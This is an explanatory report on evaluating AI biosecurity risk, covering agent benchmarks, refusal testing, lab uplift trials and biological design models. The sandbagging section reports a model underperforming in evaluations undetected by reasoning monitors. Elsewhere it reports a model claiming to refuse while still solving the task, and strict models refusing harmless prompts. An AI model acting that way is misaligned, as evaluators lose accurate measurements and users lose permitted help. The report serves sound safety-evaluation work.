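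All three tasks needed programming as well as biology, and some of the experts' mistakes were programming mistakes, so these results don't show that the models were better biologists. The human baseline is also rather uncertain, because only 9 to 13 people attempted each task.

*ABC-Bench* also includes a small test in a real laboratory. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote code for a robot to assemble DNA from a commercial kit, and a person passed back any error messages until the code ran. All three attempts produced the right DNA. The model succeeded less often in simulation, apparently because nobody made it check its work there and it didn't always do so. Simulated scores can therefore be too low as well as too high.

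ReproBAIT, a newer SecureBio test, measures how well an agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from its scientific paper. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. If agents can do this reliably, keeping a risky tool private will offer less protection once its paper is published.

An agent test can show, at most, that a model can complete a particular step with particular tools and little or no human help. That is more than a question benchmark can show. But *ABC-Bench* covers only some of the steps in one possible pathway to harm, and its two DNA design tasks take place entirely on a computer.

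### Why scores stop meaning much

Benchmarks can stop being useful, sometimes within a year or two. The simplest reason is saturation, when the best models score so high that the test can't distinguish between them. This can happen well below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. SecureBio has noticed a few VCT questions on which AI models consistently give a different answer from the experts. Once models outperform every available expert, it becomes hard to tell whether the models or the experts are right.

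Writing harder questions delays saturation for a while. SecureBio's World-Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that it believes only a handful of specialists hold. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% two months later. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of results from all its tests, run with identical settings, partly so that it can see when a test has saturated. A standard that named a benchmark would need a rule for retiring it.

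Test questions can also leak into training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that this can make a model look more capable than it is, and that developers can also optimise for a test without improving the underlying ability. WMDP is especially exposed because anyone can download its questions. Li and colleagues published them because private tests kept outside researchers from studying the problem. SecureBio keeps several of its newer tests private (Mueller and Donoughe, *SecureBio AI*, 2026). This protects the questions but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a few harmless examples, and to keep some questions hidden from all developers. If a model does much worse on the hidden questions than on the others, the others have probably leaked.

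A model might also recognise that it is taking a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected by the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI was pushing the model to evade those monitors, so the result doesn't show that the model normally does this or that any biology score is wrong.

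Evaluators can look for signs that a model is underperforming on dangerous subjects by comparing its scores there with its scores on ordinary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and 60% on SecureBio's test of everyday molecular biology, which is modelled on the VCT. The two tests may not be equally hard, so this gap of about six points means little, though a 40-point gap would need an explanation.

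These problems aren't equally bad for safety. Leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is, which wastes money and may delay a useful product. Sandbagging and refusals to answer, the most ordinary problem, make a dangerous model look safe.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. It scores 30% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 30% is a misleading measure of what the model knows, and the 75% may be too, because the questions it answered could be the easier ones. In practice, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's test on high-concern human pathogens, so its high score on the remaining questions is based on very few answers.

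A model may say it refuses a task and still help with it. In the April test, GPT-5.5 often declined a task and then offered an "alternative" that partly solved it. On one protein-design task, it said it was refusing in every run and still earned points.

Evaluators ask developers for versions of a model with reduced safeguards. A model usually has two layers of them. Filters outside the model block risky requests or answers, and developers can easily switch these off. The model itself is also trained to refuse, so evaluators need a separate version without the trained refusals, often called "helpful-only" or, in SecureBio's reports, "railfree". When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the filters were off but the trained refusals remained, and the model refused so often on the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from them.

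The version of GPT-5.6 Sol intended for release refused the DNA-screening task outright. A version without guardrails set a record on the task, though the approach it found would be inconvenient in practice.

The Forum calls this kind of test a maximal capability evaluation. It recommends testing before the developer adds safeguards, with whatever tools, extra training or prompting would bring out the model's best performance. Like Zhang, it says evaluators should assume a specific attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model but has little computing power, rather than one with unlimited resources. Otherwise, an evaluator could keep improving the model indefinitely and end up measuring their own skill at improving it.

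### Testing the safeguards themselves

Most people will use the version with safeguards, so evaluators need to test that version too, using a different kind of test. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio benchmark, measures whether a model refuses the prompts it should and answers the others. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts in three sets. The first set has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which they think a model should refuse to answer for almost everyone. The second has 149 prompts on dual-use research, which they think a model should answer only for verified researchers. The third has 144 harmless prompts, many of them borderline, which a model should always answer.

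SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on high-risk, dual-use and harmless prompts, giving each model every prompt ten times. A prompt blocked by a developer's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three other AI models voted on whether the answer contained what the user had requested. Individual models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the high-risk and dual-use prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but the strictest refused nearly a quarter of them, mostly those near the boundary with the riskier categories. The paper argues that defining this boundary more clearly would reduce such refusals.

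BioTIER doesn't measure capability, because it counts a wrong answer the same as a correct one. A weak model that answers every prompt scores much worse than a very capable model that refuses two-thirds of them, even if the weak model's advice is useless, and the capable model may be much more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and also outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. Averaging the two results into a single "biosafety score" would hide the fact that a highly capable model did not refuse about a third of the high-risk prompts.

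The two kinds of result also go out of date at different speeds. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models within weeks, the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points, one up and two down. The largest change came with the introduction of blocking outside the model, which wouldn't have altered the model's underlying knowledge. Evaluators therefore need to date refusal rates and retest them regularly.

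Marshall and colleagues call their result an upper bound on access to information, since some of the answers will be wrong or useless. The bound holds only for someone who asks directly, once, in English. They didn't test longer conversations, other languages or deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards, any of which could produce answers to questions that the model refused in the benchmark.

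A single refusal rate doesn't show which kinds of prompts a model refused. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that Beam refused 64.6% of the prompts it should have refused, ranking second among the 13 models compared. Several models in the larger SecureBio comparison exceeded 90%, so the ranking depends heavily on which models are included. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered all 149 dual-use ones would score 62.6%. So would a model that refused about 63% of each set, which would be far more worrying. A standard should require a separate refusal rate for each set, alongside the capability results.

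## Do test scores predict what a person can do in a laboratory?

A language model can outscore most virologists on a written test and still be little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. Even if the model can give the right answer, the beginner has to get that answer from it, tell it apart from wrong ones and carry out the procedure by hand. To test all of this, researchers run controlled studies of "uplift", which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as internet search.

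Until 2026 there was little public evidence on uplift. In most studies, people planned experiments or looked up information, and the few studies in real laboratories were short, very small or both. Two larger studies came out in February 2026, one in a laboratory and one on computers, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### How an uplift study works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Following the design of drug trials, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. People who choose to use a chatbot may differ from people who don't, for instance by being keener on technology,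 and random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups.

The control group had the internet because anyone can already look up papers and watch videos. If that group had no help at all, the measured benefit of the model would include things a search engine can do. Active Site blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries on search pages. It also blocked email and chat for everyone so that nobody could ask a friend for help. All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models before they were split into groups.

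Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so an uplift study needs a harmless stand-in. Active Site set five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", which imitates the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the different tasks used unrelated materials, which made the trial less realistic because participants never had to combine the steps. They also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

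Researchers also need to choose the main outcome in advance. Otherwise, they could look at the data and report whichever of dozens of measures seemed most interesting. Active Site publicly registered its main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the participants started. The staff who judged the samples saw only coded participant IDs and didn't know who had used a model. After the study ended, Active Site cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original target, because it had given participants too little starting material. It made the change before the analysts knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have used it to favour either group.

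### The laboratory result

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They got safety training but no technical teaching, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models' safety filters were switched off.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Outside forecasters also overestimated both rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite from this companion survey were 27% with models and 12% without.

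The models' best result was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of people succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for making more than one.

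Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. These results aren't independent evidence, because if more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to stay ahead at each later step even if the model gives no further help.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. A modest benefit is the best guess, but the interval also includes no effect and a slightly harmful one. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, and five tasks are not many to generalise from.

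### What four against five can show

The main result rests on the nine people who finished, five in the internet group and four in the group with models. If two more participants with models had finished, their group would have led by six to five, and the headlines might have been different. That lead wouldn't have been statistically significant either, because with five completions in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 to pass the trial's own test.

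The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people a trial needs. Suppose language models really doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting this at the conventional 5% significance level. The number per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

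- The first bracket, squared, is 7.84.
- The second bracket is 0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868, or about 0.176.
- The difference between the rates is 0.066, and its square is about 0.00436.
- The result is 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or roughly 320 people per group.

Active Site had fewer than 80 participants per group. Its one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, still needs about 250 per group, more than three times as many. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at rates this low is nearly the same as doubling the rate. If models had roughly doubled novices' chances, the trial would probably have missed it.

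The null result rules out a large effect. Four of the 77 novices with mid-2025 chatbots completed the work in eight weeks, which implies a true completion rate of somewhere between 2% and 13% under those conditions. The researchers had planned for 40% and the forecasters had predicted 27%, both far above that range.

However, the results don't rule out a doubling. The interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI models cutting completions by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. (The upper limit is the same as in the combined analysis, but the two intervals come from different calculations.) The main result was no significant difference between the groups, but that doesn't show that AI is no help to novices.

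### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the low completion rates is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions don't convey. Experienced biologists can see that cells look unhealthy, or feel that a movement with a pipette went wrong, without being able to explain how they can tell. If novices fail because they lack skills like these, textbook knowledge from a chatbot won't help them much.

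Some kinds of tacit knowledge are harder to learn than others. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio distinguish between muscle memory, expert judgement that could be written down but usually isn't, and knowledge spread across a team. They estimate that a beginner can learn pipetting and sterile technique in days with supervision or weeks without. Learning to adjust a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience offers weak protection.

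They point to the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022, and to high-school students who engineer organisms for competitions. But most of those people had teachers, so the numbers show that the skills are teachable, not that someone can pick them up alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence. More than half of the internet-only novices kept cells alive through three rounds of growth without a teacher. (Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, though their own planning figure was 53%.)

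Failures at the bench also explain less of the result than they first seemed to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, with a close look at the DNA assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. All the information was on the computer, so a language model should have been at its most useful.

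By the trial's original count, 56 people in the language-model group requested the right pieces and 12 of them made the right DNA. The other 44 may not all have failed at the lab work, because many people had hedged by requesting both right and wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA assembly task | People with language models |
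|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made the right DNA | 12 |

By this count, 31 people had a plan that could not have worked, and only 17 had a workable plan but still failed. In the transcripts, the models frequently gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

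Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) made the right DNA. If all 60 who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have made it, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right plan despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so better advice wouldn't have removed the practical barrier.

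### A large uplift on the computer

The other study's finding of such a large benefit at the computer is odd if the models failed to help novices there. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, with no laboratory work. (This is not the Zhang who proposed the profile of an assumed adversary.) Most of the team worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers.

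Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and working without them, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. Another 47 had a science or engineering background and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

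Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts using only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had scores for such experts. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed.

But the novices started from a low baseline. The critical blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives accuracies of about 5% without models and 17% with them. (That is a ratio of 3.4, so the published 4.16 may include a statistical adjustment.) Novices with models were therefore several times as accurate but still got about five in six answers wrong. Errors can matter more in a laboratory, where one wrong piece of DNA can ruin an experiment, than on a quiz that gives credit for each right answer. Models can therefore produce large uplift on questions with little visible uplift in the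 laboratory.

The two studies also measure different things. In a written test, a novice can copy the model's answer without understanding it, so the score mostly reflects the model. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, assisted novices scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, while OpenAI's o3, one of the models they could use, had scored 43.8% alone. The novices must have missed correct answers that the models could give, by asking badly, relying on the wrong model or overruling a right answer.

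Zhang and colleagues' participants could tell which condition they were in, as they could in any study like this. Most of those who answered the written questions were paid by the hour, with no reward for doing well. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to struggle through a hard question without help, which could have exaggerated the gap.

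### Overrated benchmarks or outdated models?

Some people have concluded from the laboratory trial that benchmarks exaggerate how much a model helps a real person. Another conclusion is that newer models would do better than the mid-2025 models the trial tested.

Benchmarks probably exaggerate how much a model would help a beginner in the laboratory, because experts write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A beginner doesn't know which details matter and often can't spot a wrong answer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

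The participants' behaviour fits this. In the cell task, the only one with enough successes to check, those who used the models more were no more successful. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded an image, though much laboratory work depends on what things look like. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

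There is also a good case that the models' age was to blame. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that made participants' plans fail, and that the 2025 models performed much worse than the 2026 models when prompts were poorly written. Torres has also said that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. Four new leading models with better biological abilities came out in the six months before Active Site published its results.

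Newer models would probably help novices more, but that doesn't make the benchmarks good predictors of help in the laboratory. Active Site chose its models partly for their high scores on tests of virology troubleshooting and DNA assembly, but the models gave bad advice on DNA assembly. So in 2025, a high score did not predict useful help even on a closely related task. The best scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have since risen by about ten percentage points according to SecureBio, and by as much as 17 according to figures in Hindustan Times, but neither increase is enough to tell whether the models have stopped making these particular mistakes.

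A new laboratory trial would be the best way to find out how much has changed. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article in May, but no results are known yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study of novices with and without AI, which the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. This is almost certainly the 2025 trial, because the description closely matches it and Hong and colleagues list both bodies among their funders. No results are known from any newer laboratory study by the two funders.

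### What a standard should ask of an uplift study

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group where one of the trial's senior authors worked. METR says leading biology benchmarks cost a comparable amount, an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. However, a benchmark can be run on each new model for very little money, while each trial needs new participants.

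The bigger problem is how long a laboratory trial takes. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and the analysis of the transcripts followed in November. Jasper Götting of SecureBio makes a similar complaint in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, contrasting how easy it is to spot a jump in cyber capabilities with the "costly and slow wet-lab experiments" that biology typically needs. A standard that required a full laboratory trial before every release would either delay releases by a year or, more likely, push developers to run trials too small to detect an effect.

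It would make more sense to require laboratory trials occasionally, to check whether cheaper tests predict real performance, and to repeat them when scores on those tests rise sharply. METR suggests that companies could pool money for the trials or government AI institutes could run them.

A standard should require researchers to state, before they start, the smallest improvement that would matter and how many people they need to detect it. It should also require a pilot large enough to show how hard the task is for people without AI. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% takes about 320 people per group. At the 2025 trial's cost per person, those 640 participants would cost about $8 million, though the real figure would be lower because some costs are fixed. Detecting a doubling from 30% to 60% takes only about 40 people per group. Researchers can therefore get an informative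 result much more cheaply by choosing a task of medium difficulty, or by defining a series of smaller steps in advance and scoring each one.

The participants should match the threat model, partly because trained biologists are better able than undergraduates to notice bad advice. Hindustan Times reports that PhD-level experts using Anthropic's models wrote better virology protocols, and wrote them faster, than experts with only the internet. Every protocol written with the models still contained a critical error. Skill with AI matters too, and Torres says there is still no good evidence on whether models add more risk when used by laboratory scientists or by people who are very good at using AI. A trial could include some participants with much more than four hours of training.

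Any report of a trial should give the number of successes in each group and the range of effects consistent with the data. A claim of "no significant uplift" should always include that range, because a trial that is too small can miss a real effect.

Researchers should also keep the conversations and notebooks, in secure storage and with participants' consent. The SecureBio and RAND analysis, which changed the explanation of the result, was possible only because Active Site had kept these records. Evaluators could put the same novices' questions to each new model and have experts check the advice. This can't show whether a novice would succeed in the laboratory, and a better model might have led the novices to ask different questions. But it takes days instead of a year, and it uses real questions from novices.

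## How can models that design biological sequences be evaluated?

Most tests for chatbots don't work on biological AI models. Question benchmarks require answers in words, which these models don't usually give, and uplift trials are also poorly suited to them. In its 2024 reply to the government's request for information, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said it was unclear what the control group would be for a biological model. It also considered such a trial less useful because its main concern was that these models could produce something new.

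Red-teaming a biological model can itself be dangerous, because an expert who pushes the model to its limits could end up with a harmful design that nobody had before. Experts who do the same with a chatbot mostly get information that already exists somewhere. The center generally advises against red-teaming biological models in this way, and adds that other countries could mistake it for weapons work if the US government took part.

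Making a dangerous design in a laboratory to see whether it works is also too risky. Software that predicted how harmful a sequence was would make the laboratory test unnecessary, but someone could also use it to search for more harmful sequences. Evaluators therefore have to rely on indirect methods.

### Reusing the field's own tests

Developers of biological models already compare them on performance benchmarks, and some of these can double as safety tests. One collection, ProteinGym, includes 217 sets of results from experiments in which biologists made many slightly altered versions of a protein and measured how well each one worked. The model has to predict those results without having seen them. A common score is the rank correlation, which compares the model's ordering of the versions with the measured one:

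ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of versions and d is the difference between a version's two ranks. Suppose five versions of a harmless fluorescent protein rank 1st to 5th in laboratory tests, and the model ranks them 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th. The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A perfect ordering scores 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

The center recommends running these tests on viral proteins for models that can generate sequences or structures. The data already exist, and developers know the format. Developers also want to score well, so they have little reason to hide a model's abilities, at least until high scores lead to restrictions.

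But a high score shows only that a model can judge small changes to a known protein. The model may still be unable to design a new one, and a change that helps one protein may not help a whole virus spread between people. Nobody has established what score should cause concern. Developers also have no reason to measure abilities that only an attacker would want, such as getting a DNA order past screening, so someone has to build those tests from scratch.

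### Held-out data and harmless stand-ins

Another method that takes little compute is to keep some data out of a model's training and test how well the model predicts it. For models that process DNA one letter at a time, a common measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters that remain plausible to the model at each position. It is calculated as 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct letters. A model that gives DNA's four letters equal probability scores 4, and one that always gives the correct letter a 50% chance scores 2. A score near 4 on one group of viruses suggests that the model has learned little about them.

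Testing a model on held-out sequences works only if those sequences are new to the model. Many natural sequences are closely related, so evaluators who choose at random may pick near-copies of sequences in the training data. An outside evaluator may not know what the training data were, but could partly solve that by using sequences discovered after training ended. A model that predicts natural sequences well may still fail to design a working one.

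Experiments on harmless stand-ins come closer to testing a model's ability to design. To find out whether a model could make a pathogen more transmissible, for example, the center suggests testing its designs on a harmless microbe. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have already used fine-tuned versions of Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to generate genomes for new, working viruses that infect bacteria. Such experiments show that a model can produce something that works, which a score calculated on a computer cannot show.

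It is hard to know how far such a result carries over to a dangerous pathogen. Viruses that infect bacteria grow quickly, and researchers can safely try many designs, so success with them may exaggerate what a model could do with a human virus. A failure could also be misleading if the model was trained on less data about the stand-in than about the pathogen. A stand-in more like the pathogen would make the test more informative but also riskier.

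### Which models deserve scrutiny?

Evaluators can't do this for every model, since there are hundreds of them, possibly thousands. The center proposed scrutiny for any model that meets at least one of three criteria:

- its developers claim that it has a capability of concern
- its training data include highly sensitive biological data
- its training used more than 10²³ computing operations.

Scrutiny could mean a test before release, or just a review of the developer's documents.

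Checking developers' claims takes little effort, because academics advertise what their models can do. But this check misses abilities that developers never looked for. Claims also usually describe the benefit of a capability, so reviewers have to recognise for themselves when it is a concern. For example, a paper might present a model that predicts which virus variants will escape current vaccines as a way to help companies prepare better ones. If such claims start to bring authors extra work, some will word them more modestly.

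The data criterion can cover a small model whose developers make no striking claims. The center counts data as highly sensitive if they both concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, with or without modification, and reveal something about properties such as transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion. However, outsiders cannot reliably check what data a model was trained on, and the center says the government should develop tools for doing so. The center concedes that its definition may be too narrow, because a model might gain a dangerous ability from data that look less sensitive.

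Computation is easier to measure but probably the weakest guide to danger. The threshold comes from the now-revoked executive order, which set it a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models. Even so, many models fall below it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of data the model reads), so a model with a billion parameters that read a trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 6% of the threshold. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether computation predicts the risk of such tools at all.

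The center itself makes much the same objection. It wants large models examined because they will generally be the most capable, but warns that the most dangerous model could be a smaller one with a particularly worrying ability. High computation is therefore a fair reason to examine a model, but it shouldn't be a requirement. A model would escape all three criteria only if it was small, used no data on the list and came with no worrying claims. Some dangerous models could fit that description, especially if their developers don't know what they can do.

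### Biosecurity Data Levels

The data criterion also needs an agreed list of the data that count. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jaspreet Pannu of the Johns Hopkins center says there is no expert-backed guidance on this, so some developers make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

That month, Pannu and other scientists proposed a list in *Science* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by an overlapping group (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes the list's five Biosecurity Data Levels in more detail. Each level depends on what an AI model could learn from the data.

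| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and stability, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect humans |
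| 4 | What makes a variant more dangerous than known natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics |

The level names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond. Level 0 data would stay open, and controls would tighten with each level. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their code inside a secure computing environment and take away only results that had been checked. The proposal focuses on newly created data. Restrictions would lift for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak.

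A developer could use the levels to state the highest level of data its model was trained on, which is much clearer than promising that it excluded "dangerous" data. But levels 1 to 4 cover only viruses, so a model trained on bacterial toxins would count as level 0. The levels are also based on the assumption that data on what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses function, and that the scheme would need revision if this proves generally possible. They describe the levels as hypotheses that need testing.

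### Does leaving out viral data work?

The best evidence that excluding data from training limits what a model can do comes from comparing models trained with and without the data. ESM3's developers compared two versions of their protein model. The one trained without potentially concerning viral data did worse on viral proteins but nearly as well on others. Evo 2, which was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), also did poorly on tasks involving human viruses.

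The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, however, cites work on the protein structure predictor OpenFold, where removing whole categories of protein shape from the training data made little difference. This may be because the same physical rules govern how all proteins fold, so a model can learn them from other examples. Developers therefore need to test whether excluding data has removed an ability.

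Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, can undo some of the effect of excluding data from a model's original training. Within weeks of the first Evo model's release, a third party had fine-tuned it on data that included viral sequences. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded. The fine-tuned model was better than the released one at predicting human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants would evade immunity.

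Leaving out data weakens the released model, but someone who has the data can restore at least part of the ability. It is unclear how much of the ability returned, because the fine-tuned model was compared with the released Evo 2, not with a version trained on all the data from the start. The result also concerns prediction, and doesn't show that the fine-tuned model could design a working virus. The researchers favour controls on data, so an independent repeat would be useful.

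A standard should therefore treat data exclusion in an open-weight model like any other removable safeguard. Evaluators would ideally test the model both as released and after fine-tuning, although this means creating a more dangerous model and keeping it secure. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for fine-tuning would make it safer to publish models openly. Their argument is reasonable for data that don't exist yet, but such controls do nothing about data already on the internet.

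### The RAND–CLTR index

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, have tried to decide systematically which AI-enabled biological tools to examine first. Their *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) divides the tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties. The team found 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. It gave each a single score that combined its potential for misuse, its maturity and how easily people could get it.

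RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning that they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Over 60% of the Red tools are open source.

The team deliberately picked advanced tools, so its 23% figure doesn't show what share of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The 1,074 tools it didn't assess could include the small, specialised kind that worries the Johns Hopkins center. A combined score can also hide the reason for a rating. A very capable tool that few people can get might score the same as a weaker one that anyone can download, even though the two call for different responses.

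The index helps evaluators choose which tools to test, but it doesn't replace the tests. It also dates quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building an observatory to track new tools continuously and a calculator that developers can use to assess their own models. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, which is wise, because developers will supply the answers themselves.

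### A poor fit for academic developers

A standard written for a large AI company would assume that the developer has safety staff, keeps the model on its own servers and can change the safeguards after release. University groups often meet none of these conditions. In a preliminary analysis, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found that most biological models have openly available weights, and that the vast majority of their developers neither discuss nor take any biosecurity measures.

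Publishing the weights lets other scientists check the work and build on it, and it earns academics credit. But a worrying test result comes too late if the weights are already public. Testing before release is harder for a small group, because it takes money and expertise and the group may fear the stigma of a bad result. A national standard would also reach only some of these developers, since the 57 tools in the index come from 24 countries.

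More than 100 people, many of them academics who develop models that design biological sequences, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release, so unwillingness is probably not the main obstacle to evaluation. But when Pannu and colleagues' article appeared in 2025, nobody had published a third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

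The center suggests reviewing some projects before they receive funding, as already happens with risky laboratory research, and adding money reserved for evaluation to grants. An early review has to rely on what a model will probably be able to do, so it will miss unexpected capabilities. But it comes while developers can still change the training data or decide not to publish the weights. A standard for academics could start with a short form on the model's purpose, data and release plans. It would require a test only if the answers raised a concern, and most groups would only have to fill in the form.

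### Testing agents and tools together

Many biological tools are hard to use. They often lack a simple interface, and users have to prepare the data, choose settings and interpret the output. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that language-model agents could do much of this work for users, and recommends testing the agents and tools together.

Lee and colleagues at RAND tested how well seven language models, running as agents, could use such tools. They first tested whether the agents could choose a suitable tool, using 61 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the 32 questions about what a tool does, many models scored around 80%. This is impressive for the multiple-choice version, which had 53 options, though the agents could search the web. All seven did worse on the other 29 questions, which described a biological goal. Refusals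 explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the biological context alone.

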